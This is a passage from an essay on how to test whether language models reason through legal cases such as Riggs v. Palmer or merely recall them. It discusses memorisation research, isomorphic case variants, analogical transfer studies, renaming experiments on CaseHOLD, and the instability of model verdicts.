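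But the same training also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen, and training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. In one test, GPT-4o-mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps. Its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from near zero to 52%. Guessing would succeed once in 256 tries, and Xie and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁴ different puzzles of that size, so the model can't have reached 52% by looking up stored answers. Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose during training, even though the share of solved training puzzles that it got wrong after a small change fell. The score rose despite this because the model was solving many more of the training puzzles.

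Llama3-8B improved even after training on answer keys that each contained at least one mistake. Most of those keys still gave some characters their correct roles, so the model had something to learn from, but it couldn't have improved by copying the keys. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every key was wrong. Xie and colleagues leave open whether the models learned the general method or shortcuts that work only for some puzzles.

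These results are from 2024, when most models found the puzzles very hard. By February 2025, o3-mini on its high setting was solving 83% of the eight-person puzzles, according to *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025). That paper, by a different team, used the same memorisation score to compare two ways of training a small model. Training the model on its own correct answers raised its memorisation score quickly but its accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries puzzles and is rewarded for correct answers, raised accuracy on new puzzles much more, with little or no rise in memorisation. On eight-person puzzles, a size it had not trained on, the model's accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. Reasoning can therefore improve alongside memorisation or without much of it.

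There is also evidence that a model can work out one answer and give another from memory. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained very small models from scratch on four-digit addition, with 5% of the sums deliberately wrong. One false example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the true total is 5485). Early in training, the models gave the correct first digit even for the corrupted sums, and they learned the false answers only later. Du and colleagues then examined a finished model to see which first digit they could read off at each of its four layers. At the second layer, they found the correct digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. By the third layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

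So even proof that an answer came from memory wouldn't show that the model did no reasoning. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently, and addition is very different from statutory interpretation. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) concludes that models can build on memorised material to generalise. If that holds for law, a model that has memorised *Riggs* might better handle a case about an insurance beneficiary who murders the insured.

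### The objection from precedent

A lawyer may object that recalling a case is part of legal reasoning, because judges have to follow precedent. A New York judge deciding whether a murderer can inherit from his victim is supposed to remember *Riggs* and apply it. Law examiners also regard having read the case as preparation rather than cheating.

This is right about judges and students, but they also have to tell which new cases a remembered case governs. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for judicial tasks, describes this as identifying a decision's *ratio decidendi*, the ground on which the court decided it, and telling leading authorities apart from cases that only look similar. Anyone who reads *Riggs* as holding that a person who causes a death can never inherit will wrongly disinherit the grandson in the accident case.

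*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) defines this skill formally. It describes each case as a set of factors, which are legally relevant facts that favour one side. A distinction is a factor that helped the winner of the old case and is missing from the new one, or a factor that favours the old loser and appears only in the new one. The deliberate killing in *Riggs* favoured the aunts, who won, and it is missing from the accident version, so it is a distinction. Swapping the farm for a boat doesn't create one, because the kind of property favours neither side.

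A lawyer can play down a distinction if another fact in the new case supports the same legal point. Suppose the grandfather's death was an accident but the grandson had forged the will. The aunts could then argue that he was still trying to profit from his own wrong. A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if no other fact in the new case supports that point. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and can't play it down. If the grandson is innocent and the will is genuine, the absence of a crime is a significant distinction, and *Riggs* doesn't decide the case.

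Researchers tested six models from mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 253 pairs of cases for each task. A program had generated the cases, so there were no famous outcomes to remember. The models were good at listing the distinctions between two cases but much worse at working out which ones mattered. They were right 65% to 92% of the time when judging whether a lawyer could emphasise or play down a given distinction, and 11% to 34% of the time when asked to find every significant one. In that last task, one omission made the whole answer wrong. The models also worked from lists of factors and a diagram of how the factors relate, which is not how lawyers meet a case. Newer models may well do better.

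The comparison with law students is also limited. A professor can easily write a variation on *Riggs* that a student hasn't seen, but so many variations are already in print that it is much harder to tell whether a model has distinguished a case itself or recalled a published answer.

The lawyer's objection holds when the task is to state existing law. If someone asks whether a murderer can inherit from his victim in New York, the model should report the settled rule. A model that reasoned from scratch and sided with Gray would give bad advice, however well it argued. The same goes for a new dispute whose facts match a binding precedent in every relevant respect. The model still has to recall the law that applies in the court concerned. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) sets out the usual conditions: a precedent binds only courts under the authority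 of the court that made it, and it can lose its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or if the original judges disregarded a precedent that bound them. *Riggs*, for example, binds the lower courts of New York but not the courts of other states.

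## When a new case has the same structure as an old one

To find out whether a model can apply the reasoning in *Riggs* to a case it hasn't read, a test writer needs an isomorphic variant, which is a new case with the same legally relevant structure as the old one but a different surface. The surface includes the names, place, period, kind of property and wording. The structure is harder to identify, and two people can easily disagree about whether a new case has kept it.

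It helps to think of the variant as a mapping, which pairs each person, thing and event in the old case with a counterpart in the new one. The variant is isomorphic if the mapping preserves:

- what the rule's words cover;
- what the rule is for;
- how the facts stand to the words and to the purpose;
- what follows if a court applies the words literally, and what follows if it applies the purpose.

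Let m be the mapping, and let R be any legally relevant relation between two items a and b. R(a, b) must be true in the old case exactly when R(m(a), m(b)) is true in the new one. For example, Elmer Palmer wrongfully caused his grandfather's death. If m pairs Elmer with a farmhand and the death with a fall from a bridge, the farmhand must have wrongfully caused the fall. The pairings must also stay the same throughout, so if the farmhand is Elmer's counterpart as the wrongdoer, he must also be Elmer's counterpart as the person who gains.

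### Puzzles with the same form

Psychologists borrowed the word "isomorphic" from mathematics to study whether people who have solved one puzzle can use what they learned on another. In 1977 John Hayes and Herbert Simon published work on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In another version of the puzzle, three monsters of different sizes pass around globes of different sizes, under fixed rules, until each monster has the globe that matches its size. The puzzles are isomorphic because every position in one corresponds to a position in the other, and a legal move connects two positions in one exactly when a legal move connects their counterparts in the other.

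Puzzles with the same structure aren't always equally hard. When researchers replaced the missionaries and cannibals in a river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, people took about as long to solve it. In a different puzzle, about monsters holding globes, people took about twice as long when the monsters had to change the size of their globes instead of passing them. In 1985 Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon reported that one version of the Tower of Hanoi took people 29 minutes and another less than two. A legal variant can likewise have the same structure as the original and still be harder, so the test writer has to measure difficulty separately.

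Practice on one version of a problem also helps less with another than one might expect. Bassok and Holyoak (1989) describe this lack of transfer as one of the most persistent results in the field. In their experiments, students who had learned a physics topic almost never applied it to algebra problems with the same structure. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) found that practice on a different version gave no benefit at the first attempt and a clear benefit only by the third.

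Gick and Holyoak tested transfer between stories with almost nothing in common on the surface in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). Students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their strength adds up only there. Some students had first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines under the roads would go off if a large force passed but not if a small group did, so he sent small groups down all the roads at the same time.

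In one experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students (92%) found the solution. Without the hint, 3 of 15 (20%) did, and two of those three gave only part of it and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so most of the students without a hint had the answer in memory but didn't connect it with the tumour. In a follow-up without the irrelevant stories, 43% of the students who read about the general solved the problem before any hint, including two who solved it before reading the story, and 76% had solved it after a hint. Only 8% of a separate group that read no story solved it.

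People seem to need a surface resemblance to think of an earlier problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that spontaneous transfer is much rarer when two problems come from different fields and look different. Resemblance can also mislead. In experiments by Ross, students learned several methods for solving probability problems, each with its own example about a topic such as dice or exam scores. The students often did a human version of template matching, choosing the method whose example looked like the new problem even when it was the wrong method.

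If models are like people in this respect, a legal variant's new surface details should make a model less likely to retrieve the stored verdict. But a model may be much better than a student at recognizing the old case. To check, a tester can adapt the experiment with the hint, giving the model the variant once as it stands and once with a note that *Riggs v. Palmer* may be relevant. If the model succeeds only with the note, it probably could apply the reasoning in *Riggs* but didn't connect it to the variant without help. Success without the note is harder to interpret, because a model can also decide the case from the rule and the facts without using *Riggs* at all.

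### Two new versions of Riggs

In outline, a rule in *Riggs* gives someone a benefit when an event occurs, that person wrongfully causes the event, and the rule's text has no exception for people who do so.

A variant needs two more details from the opinions, which the New York Courts publish in full. Earl stressed that Elmer could not have been sure of inheriting without the murder, since he might have died first or his grandfather might have changed the will. A variant that makes the benefit certain from the start therefore removes one of Earl's arguments. Gray relied on a clause under which no will "shall be revoked or altered otherwise" than in the ways the statute listed, and his best argument is lost if the variant leaves that clause out.

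A near variant keeps the killing for gain and changes the setting:

> A statute in a mountain district allows the holder of a summer pasture to enter one person's name in a public register. When the holder dies, the pasture and the herd go to that person. The holder can change the entry only by signing a new one in front of the registrar. If there is no valid entry, the holder's cousins take everything. The district assembly passed the statute so that holders could choose who would carry on after them. Marta Oriel entered the name of her farmhand, Joren Vike. When Joren heard she had an appointment with the registrar, he loosened the planks of a footbridge she crossed every morning, and she fell to her death. A jury convicted him of murder. He claims the pasture and the herd, and Marta's two cousins object. No statute or earlier decision in the district deals with a person who kills the holder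 who named him.

A far variant changes the wrong and the benefit as well:

> The warden of a town fair opens it each June and receives the rent from two houses. By statute, a warden may name a deputy in a sealed letter to the town clerk, and when the office falls vacant the deputy takes it for life. Only a warden in office can change the deputy, and only by a new sealed letter. If there is no valid letter, the office goes to the fair's two senior stewards. The legislature passed the statute so that wardens could choose their successors. Agnes Holm named Peter Dray. When Dray heard that she was about to name someone else, he forged letters in which she appeared to take bribes from stallholders. The town council voted to remove her, and under the statute such a vote is final. A jury later convicted Dray of the forgery. Holm has moved abroad and doesn't want the office back. Dray claims it,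 and the stewards object. No statute or earlier decision deals with a deputy who brings about the vacancy.

The mapping looks like this:

| | *Riggs* | Pasture case | Fair case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit under the words | Farm, to the person in the will | Pasture and herd, to the person in the register | Office and rents, to the person in the letter |
| Event that triggers it | Testator's death | Holder's death | Vacancy in the office |
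| Purpose of the rule | To carry out owners' last wishes | To let holders choose who carries on | To let wardens choose their successors |
| Wrongful act | Poisoning | Loosening the bridge | Forging the letters |
| Winner on the literal words | Elmer | Joren | Dray |
| Winner with an implied exception | The aunts | The cousins | The stewards |

The pasture case meets the definition fairly easily. Joren could not be sure of the herd while Marta was alive, and killing her took away the power to choose that the statute was meant to protect. The cousins can therefore argue from the statute's purpose, or from the maxim against profiting by one's own crime. Joren can reply that the statute allows one way of changing an entry, that Marta didn't use it, and that the criminal court has already punished him. The case is useful against verbatim recall but not much use against template matching, because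 a model can still get it right by matching it to the type "killer claims his victim's property".

The fair case needs more care, and several of its details are there to rule out differences from *Riggs*. Holm is alive, so she could send the clerk another letter if that power were not limited to a warden in office. Francis Palmer was dead and could not change his will. The office has almost no duties because readers might otherwise refuse to make a forger a treasurer or a judge simply because he was unfit for the work. That reason would not apply in *Riggs*, since owning a farm does not require good character.

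Holm also has to be the one who names the deputy. If the town council did, Francis Palmer would have two counterparts, Holm as the person wronged and the council as the giver of the benefit. The argument about honouring the victim's wishes would then not apply to the new case. Gick and Holyoak point out a similar fault in their own material. The army corresponds to the rays nearly everywhere, but the mines could destroy the army, whereas the rays could destroy the healthy tissue.

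In the fair case, a lawyer could still argue that a vote obtained by forgery is void even if the statute makes such votes final. The office would then never have fallen vacant, and the stewards' side would win without any implied exception. No similar argument was available in the Palmer case, because Francis Palmer was clearly dead. The word "wilfully" in *Kirby* creates the same kind of defect. The writer could tighten the statute further, for example by making the office vacant from the moment of the vote "whatever the grounds". But Dray could then argue that the legislature had considered false grounds and still made no exception for deputies, which would strengthen his side.

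The far variant also can't be entirely new to a model. Earl's list of maxims includes one against profiting by one's own fraud, which applies to Dray almost word for word, and that passage probably appears many times in the model's training data. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) predicted that people would transfer a solution more easily once they had formed a schema, a general outline of the problem and its solution, from concrete examples. A model's training data includes *Riggs*, the life insurance case that Earl cited, and many later decisions that apply them, which is plenty of material for a schema about wrongdoers who claim benefits. If the model rules against Dray, it may have recognised that the maxim covers him. That is a real legal skill and more than verbatim recall, but it doesn't show that the model considered the statute's purpose.

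### Which facts belong to the structure

Applying the definition means deciding which facts are "legally relevant", and that is a matter of interpretation. Elmer's motive is an example. Earl wrote that Elmer killed his grandfather "expressly to vest himself with an estate", and both variants keep that motive. In 1918 the defendants in another New York case, *Van Alstyne v. Tuffy*, argued that the rule in *Riggs* required it. The judge found no evidence that Tuffy had killed to get the property, and held that the plaintiffs didn't need any. If he was right, a killing in a fit of temper would also be isomorphic to *Riggs*, though on a narrower reading it would be a different case.

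Earl applied his reasoning in *Riggs* beyond wills. He held that Elmer could not take the farm as an heir either, although an heir's claim comes from the law and not from anyone's choice. Lawyers had also cited *Owens v. Owens*, a North Carolina decision they considered very similar. A wife had been an accessory to her husband's murder, and the court still gave her dower, a widow's share of his property. Earl refused to follow it, reasoning that dower exists for women who have the misfortune to lose a husband's support, and this woman had brought the loss on herself. So he thought the same principle applied even though the husband had chosen nothing and the dower law had a different purpose. Someone who accepts this broad reading can build variants much further from the original than someone who thinks *Riggs* is about wills.

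If Meyer is right that Elmer's light sentence led to the decision, then the sentence is also part of the case's structure, and neither variant includes one. A cautious writer can keep every fact that either opinion relied on, plus any that later scholars have shown to be important. But this makes the new case easier to recognise, since few other stories combine a threatened change of will, a list of ways to revoke it, a killing and a short sentence.

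Judges have disagreed even about whether the text addresses murderers. The panel that ruled for Elmer in *Preston v. Palmer* (New York Supreme Court, 1887) thought the legislature might want to bar killers from inheriting, but that judges could not do it themselves. Gray thought the text did cover the case, because he took its list of ways to revoke a will as complete. Earl denied that there was a gap. He thought the lawmakers knew that continental codes barred killers and left the point out because the common law already covered it. The judge in *In re the Estate of Sparks* (New York Surrogate's Court, 1939) held that the legislature had never meant terms such as "next of kin" and "surviving spouse" to include a murderer. On that reading, the text excludes the killer and does not conflict with the statute's purpose. The best a test writer can do is reproduce the disputed wording, including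 the closed list, and let the reader decide what it means.

Replacing murder with forgery may preserve the structure but change the moral weight. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, found that when people judged quickly whether someone had broken a rule, they were influenced by how blameworthy the person was. The effect disappeared under conditions that encouraged analysis. If a model disinherits Joren but lets Dray keep the office, it may have missed the common structure, or it may have treated forgery as not serious enough to justify departing from the rule's wording, which is a defensible legal position.

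Two more cases would help separate these explanations. In one, Dray kills Holm to get the office. In the other, the pasture passes to the named person once doctors certify that the holder can no longer farm, and Joren forges the certificates. Together with the original pair, these cover murder and forgery in both settings. If a model excludes the wrongdoer in both murder cases but in neither forgery case, it is probably responding to the seriousness of the crime. If it excludes him in both pasture cases but in neither fair case, it is more likely responding to the setting.

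Moving *Riggs* to the present day without changing anything else is also risky. Many US states now have slayer statutes, which contain the exception that Earl had to supply, so a model that disinherits a modern Elmer in those states is applying a statute as written. New York has never enacted such a statute, according to the law firm Farrell Fritz's article *Appellate Division Upholds Equitable Extension of Slayer Rule* (2014), so the question there is still one of common law. But a New York judge would now start from *Riggs* as binding precedent, whereas Gray could say there was no precedent in the state for the facts.

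New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* summarises the real appeal of a man named Brandon. His wife had died after her mother, and he stood to receive the mother's property through his wife's estate. The court ruled against him, and in New York Courts' *Matter of Edwards* it began its analysis with *Riggs*. The judges had to decide how far an established rule extended when the property had first passed to an innocent person, whereas Earl had to decide whether such a rule existed. Both variants keep Earl's question by using an invented place and stating that no statute or earlier decision covers the point.

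### Variations that teach nothing

Lawyers have long invented variations, and some doubt that it has been worth the effort. On 1 April 2012 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum announced on his blog that Schauer had written a paper called "No More Vehicles in the Park". The abstract listed an ambulance, a tricycle, a motorised wheelchair, a radio-controlled toy car, a tank memorial and a silent hovercraft. It then drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criticism of thought experiments as "intuition pumps", stories that provoke a strong reaction without necessarily giving a good reason for it. It concluded that many or all of the park variations could teach us nothing valuable about legal rules, and that people should stop producing them.

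The paper never existed. Its abstract was an April Fools' joke that Schauer didn't write, so it isn't evidence of what he or Dennett thought about the park rule. Struchiner and colleagues reprint the abstract and take its point partly seriously. They wouldn't ban new variations, but they think legal theorists should run experiments as well as invent examples. Schlag's *No Vehicles in the Park* had already made a similar complaint in earnest, saying that scholars introduced each new vehicle to support or defeat a favoured theory of interpretation.

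The criticism is fair for a variation like the silent hovercraft. It differs from a car in its noise, its effect on the grass, its danger to people on foot and perhaps in whether it counts as a vehicle. Hart gave no purpose for his rule, so if a model lets the hovercraft in, nobody can tell which difference mattered. A stranger object would make the question newer but leave the same problem. To be useful in a test, a variation needs a stated purpose for the rule and a prediction, made in advance, of how a reader who follows the words would answer and how one who follows the purpose would.

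The pasture and fair cases meet that requirement, but the worry about intuition pumps applies to the pasture case in another way. Murder for money is so repellent that a reader may rule against the murderer first and look for a legal reason afterwards. The fair case is less shocking, so it relies less on disgust. Both cases have the same expected answer as *Riggs*, so neither can show whether a model would change its answer if there were no wrongdoing. Testing that requires a separate technique, which is to reverse a decisive fact.

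### Checking a variant before use

The writer of a variant is badly placed to judge it because they already know which parts should correspond. Independent lawyers can judge it better if they don't know which case it comes from. Each writes down what the rule's words cover, what the rule is for, which facts matter and who wins on each reading. They should also list every way to reach the expected verdict without making an exception, which would reveal the argument that the council's vote was void. Other lawyers do the same for *Riggs*, and the writer compares the two sets of answers. If lawyers disagree about the variant on the same point that divides the lawyers reading *Riggs*, the variant may be working well, since it has reproduced a real dispute.

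Two cases can differ in structure even when the lawyers agree that they should have the same outcome. Gick and Holyoak used two stories, one about the attack on the fortress and one about a military parade. The setting and the general's solution were similar, but the parade story posed a different problem. Two groups of 17 students rated how strongly the stories suggested various solutions to the tumour problem, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Yet when other students tried to solve the tumour problem, 76% succeeded after reading about the attack and only 49% after reading about the parade. The ratings did not reflect the difference between the stories' problems, though it substantially affected how many students succeeded. Some cases about the park rule that were meant to match, discussed later, also turned out not to.

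Lay readers can help find differences in moral weight or plausibility that lawyers have learned to ignore. Struchiner and colleagues' first study offers a good model for the questions to ask them. In it, 272 volunteers, most of them without legal training, read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had annoyed the customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases, which included a stuffed dog, a dog in a realistic pig costume, and a dog so quiet that people took it for a toy. They said whether the customer had broken the rule and rated, on separate seven-point scales, whether the thing was a dog, whether it looked and behaved like one, and whether it had bothered other customers. The ratings for "was a dog" and "bothered other customers" correspond to the rule's text and its purpose, so the researchers could see which one the verdicts followed.

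For the fair case, readers could rate how clearly the statute's words give Dray the office, how much his taking it would serve the statute's purpose, and how blameworthy he is. A second group would answer the same questions about Elmer. If the two groups' ratings are close for text and purpose but far apart for blame, the writer knows that the variant has mainly changed blame and can allow for that.

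A close match between two groups' average ratings is informative only if both groups are large enough. The margin of error on the difference between the averages is roughly 1.96 × s × √(2/n), where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the number of readers in each group. If s is 1.5, two groups of 17 give a margin of about one point on a seven-point scale, so the true difference could be large even if the averages match. With two groups of 70, the margin is about half a point. The writer should decide beforehand how big a difference is acceptable.

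Writing variants by hand is slow, so test writers may ask a language model to draft them. A model asked for a new case like *Riggs* may return the old one with a few changes, such as an impatient nephew, a poisoned drink and a rich uncle's will. It may also give the statute an exception for killers, because modern statutes often have one, or leave out the closed list that Gray relied on. The writer can give the model the structure without naming the case, and forbid wills, poison, grandparents and farms. A program can then check each draft for runs of words shared with the published opinions and common summaries.

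A program won't detect a familiar plot retold in new words, so the writer can ask several lawyers and a different model which famous case the draft resembles. If they all name *Riggs* immediately, the draft may still work as a near variant, but not as a far one. The model being tested should also not write the draft, because its own story is likely to follow patterns it already handles well.

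## Renaming the cases

The smallest change a test writer can make to a case is to rename it, which means replacing the parties, case name, citation and places with fictitious ones and keeping everything else the same. None of those details affects who should win, so the right answer doesn't change. If a model relied on the name to find its answer, it should now do worse. Renaming also takes little work, because a program can do it to thousands of passages.

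### Fictitious citations

*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tried this on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice dataset based on US court opinions. When American judges cite a case, they often add a note in parentheses giving its holding, the legal rule that the case established or applied. Each question shows a passage with that note removed, and the model must pick the missing holding from five options. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other cases.

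GPT-4o had a macro F1 score of 0.744 on the 5,314 published test questions. This score runs from 0 to 1 and, on CaseHOLD, is almost the same as the share of right answers. Arvin then told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each passage by replacing every name with a plausible one and changing the numbers and court in every citation, while leaving the legal reasoning alone. In one example, *In re Allstate* became *In re Nationwide*, the Fifth Circuit became the Sixth, and "Ellenburg, 519 F.3d at 198" became "Johnson, 620 P.2d at 345". The median passage needed 91 single-character edits, about a tenth of its length. GPT-4o's score fell only to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

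Arvin calls this encouraging but not conclusive, which seems fair. The edits left nine-tenths of a typical passage and all five options unchanged, so a model that had memorised an opinion could still recognise it from the sentences around the citation. Arvin argues that the edits disguised the text well enough, because other researchers have found that even one extra space in a prompt can change a model's response. But if models are that sensitive, a changed answer is poor evidence that the edits stopped the model from recognising the opinion.

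Some of the new citations were also faulty. One cites a Ninth Circuit decision to P.2d, but the Ninth Circuit is a federal court and P.2d publishes state court decisions. Such a passage might be harder for a model that has learned how American citations work, for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Knowing a case without relying on it

A model might score as well after renaming because it hadn't learned about the case in training, or because it had but didn't need that information to answer. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, separated these possibilities by repeating Arvin's test and adding two more. One removed only the citation of the case in question from the passage. The other removed the passage and showed just that citation and the five options.

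Demir started with 500 random CaseHOLD questions and kept the 406 whose rewritten passages passed an automatic check. Six ordinary language models answered these questions, as did four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the ten models, including one decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider.

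| Model | Original | Names fictitious | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| pplx-decider | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Small | 73.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

Fictitious names lowered the scores of the four decision models by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, and those of the six language models by 2.0 to 5.7. Yet when given only the citation, all ten models did much better than the 20% expected from guessing. The decision models scored between 42% and 71%, and the language models between 35% and 74%.

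The formula for kappa gives a rough estimate of how many cases a model had learned in training. If Gemini had learned some of the cases and answered at random on the rest, it had learned (74.4 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 68%, of them. The same calculation gives 18% for GPT-4o-mini. These are probably overestimates, because a citation can help a model that wasn't trained on the case. For instance, a telephone company's name suggests a dispute about telephone charges. Testing the models with only an invented citation would have given a better baseline than 20%, but Demir didn't do this.

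Losses from fictitious names were not largest for the models that had memorised the most cases, although they should have been if failing to recognise the cases had caused them. The decision model pplx-decider had memorised far more cases than Mistral Small but lost 0.7 points, while Mistral Small lost 5.7. Mistral Small lost only 1.5 points when the citation was removed altogether, which hides the cited case just as well, so most of its larger loss probably came from something else in the rewritten passages. Gemini seems to rely more on memory, since it scored highest on the citation alone and lost the most, 5.2 points, when the citation was missing.

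Many of these differences are too small to interpret. With 406 questions, if one answer in ten switches between right and wrong, the margin of error on the change in score is about three points.

Demir concludes that the models know much of the case law but do not depend on it. That seems right for CaseHOLD, because the passage often gives the answer away. In one of Arvin's examples, the text discusses when the Coast Guard may search a ship, and only one option mentions searches on the high seas, so a reader can pick it without having heard of the defendant. All eight models that Arvin tested chose it.

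Stable answers can also count against a model. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" in thirty CaseHOLD questions, and between 0% and 21.7% of the answers changed, depending on the model. Arvin had taken this kind of stability as a good sign, but Sadhu and colleagues were testing whether a model's answer depends on the precedent it names as its reason, and mostly it did not. Both readings make sense. It is good that the model can follow the passage, but a lawyer should be wary when it then credits the answer to a case that made no difference.

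### Riggs under another name

CaseHOLD mostly contains cases that few people have heard of, and each question comes with a passage that helps. *Riggs* is different, because the facts that a model has to reason about are also the facts that make the case famous. Here is a renamed version:

> Henry Colter, a farmer in the state of Wexmoor, made a will that left small legacies to his two daughters, Mrs Lane and Mrs Aldous, and the rest of his property to his grandson Walter. Walter lived with his grandfather and knew what the will gave him. Walter poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing the will. A jury convicted Walter of murder. The statutes of Wexmoor list the ways to revoke or alter a will and rule out all others. They do not mention a beneficiary who kills the testator, and no court in the state has decided such a case. Walter claims the farm, and the daughters object.

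Every name has changed, but the grandson still poisons his grandfather over a will, so anyone who has studied the case would recognise it by the third sentence. A model that disinherits Walter may still be relying on recall or template matching.

*Kirby* has the same problem. A tester can rename the sheriff, the mail carrier and the steamboat, but the story is still about an officer who delays the mail by arresting its carrier for murder. The park rule has no parties or citation to rename. Its only setting is the park, and moving it to a beach or a hospital car park would change what the rule might be for.

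New names aren't always neutral either. If Wexmoor were a real state with a slayer statute, moving the case there would change the law that applies. Personal names can suggest race, and *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) swaps them deliberately to look for bias in models' decisions. A tester can guard against such effects by using several sets of names and checking that they all give the same result.

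Rewriting the whole story hides the original case better than renaming it does. Researchers have paraphrased tax cases, and *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) uses newly worded stories about rules. But the more a tester rewrites, the more likely the answer is to change for a reason other than memory.

### Answers that change anyway

Models change their answers even to questions they can't have memorised. So if a model answers that Elmer should lose the farm but Walter should keep it, that doesn't prove it memorised the answer only under the original name.

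In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes. In one of them, Steve's policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident damages the GPS unit in his car. The researchers asked each model whether an ordinary speaker of English would say that the policy covers the loss. They worded the question in nine ways, for example by ending it with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", asking whether the loss was *not* covered, or offering two lettered options in either order. Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

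That figure makes the models look a little worse than they were, because some of the questions would confuse people too, such as whether they disagree that somebody is not covered. Without the four most disruptive versions, the models were consistent in about a third of the pairings. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 disputes. But three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

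Forgetting can't explain all of this. One of the models, GPT-2, was released in 2019, and the disputes date from 2023, so it had no stored answers to lose. Yet it never gave the same verdict in all nine versions. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, suggests a simpler cause for changes of this kind. In a yes-or-no question, the verdict "no" is also a particular word and usually the last option. A model with a slight bias toward that word or position will change its verdicts when either changes.

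Most of these models are old, and none reasoned before answering. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up study found GPT-5 fairly steady when it reasoned first. But they also cite Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that commercial models with a reasoning step could give different answers when asked the same legal question in exactly the same words, so reasoning may not have solved the problem.

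*AFL-Law*, a 2026 set of tests, provides similar evidence. It altered 100 Indian Supreme Court cases in ways that should not affect the verdict. The alterations were to add an irrelevant expert's opinion in favour of one side, describe the case in terms that favoured one side, or translate it from English into Hindi, Chinese or Spanish. The expert's opinion changed 37% of Grok 4-3's verdicts and 33% of Llama 4's. Slanted descriptions changed 71% of GPT-5.4's verdicts (76% when it reasoned for longer) and 100% of Grok 4-20-R's.

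These judgments are published, so the models' training data may well include the outcomes. But we would not expect a model repeating a memorized outcome to switch sides when the description became more sympathetic to one party. If anything, such a switch is evidence against recall.

Other researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, found that decisions flipped 28.6% of the time on average when the same facts were told differently, for example more or less vividly. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, report almost no effect from emotional framing in decisions governed by rules, including legal ones. The two teams tested different kinds of framing, which may explain part of the gap. A tester therefore can't assume that the rate of instability from another experiment will apply to their own.

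Translation was less disruptive in *AFL-Law*, though the results varied by language. Longer reasoning helped with Chinese and Spanish but not with Hindi. A translated case may also raise a different legal question. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports a strong association between the language of a question and the country whose institutions a chatbot assumes. A model given *Riggs* in French might therefore apply the written bar in the continental codes that Earl mentioned, and would not need to consider an implied exception.

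### Separating memory from instability

A tester who renames a case should also reword it with the original names left in, to see how often rewording alone changes the answer. Sadhu and colleagues ran a similar test with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When they only reworded the question, five models changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of their verdicts. When they asked about a different article of the human rights convention, the range was 31.0% to 58.6%. The rewording range is the useful comparison for a renaming test. If renaming changes 20% of a model's verdicts and rewording changes 18%, the names explain only about two percentage points.

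Arvin had no such baseline, so instability could account for most of the 12% of answers that changed. The average score can't show whether it did, because gains and losses cancel out. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine and finance, found that models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across phrasings.

It helps to count the gains and losses separately. If renaming a case makes it no harder, instability should correct about as many answers as it spoils, whereas losing a memorised answer should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. Let L be the number of answers that go from right to wrong, and G the number that go from wrong to right. Then

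z = (L − G) / √(L + G)

and a value above about 2 would be unlikely if gains and losses were equally likely. In Arvin's test about 640 answers changed, and the score fell by 0.016, which is roughly 85 answers. So L − G is about 85 and L + G is at most 640, which makes z at least 3.3. The small loss was probably real, but faulty citations could have caused it as easily as lost memory.

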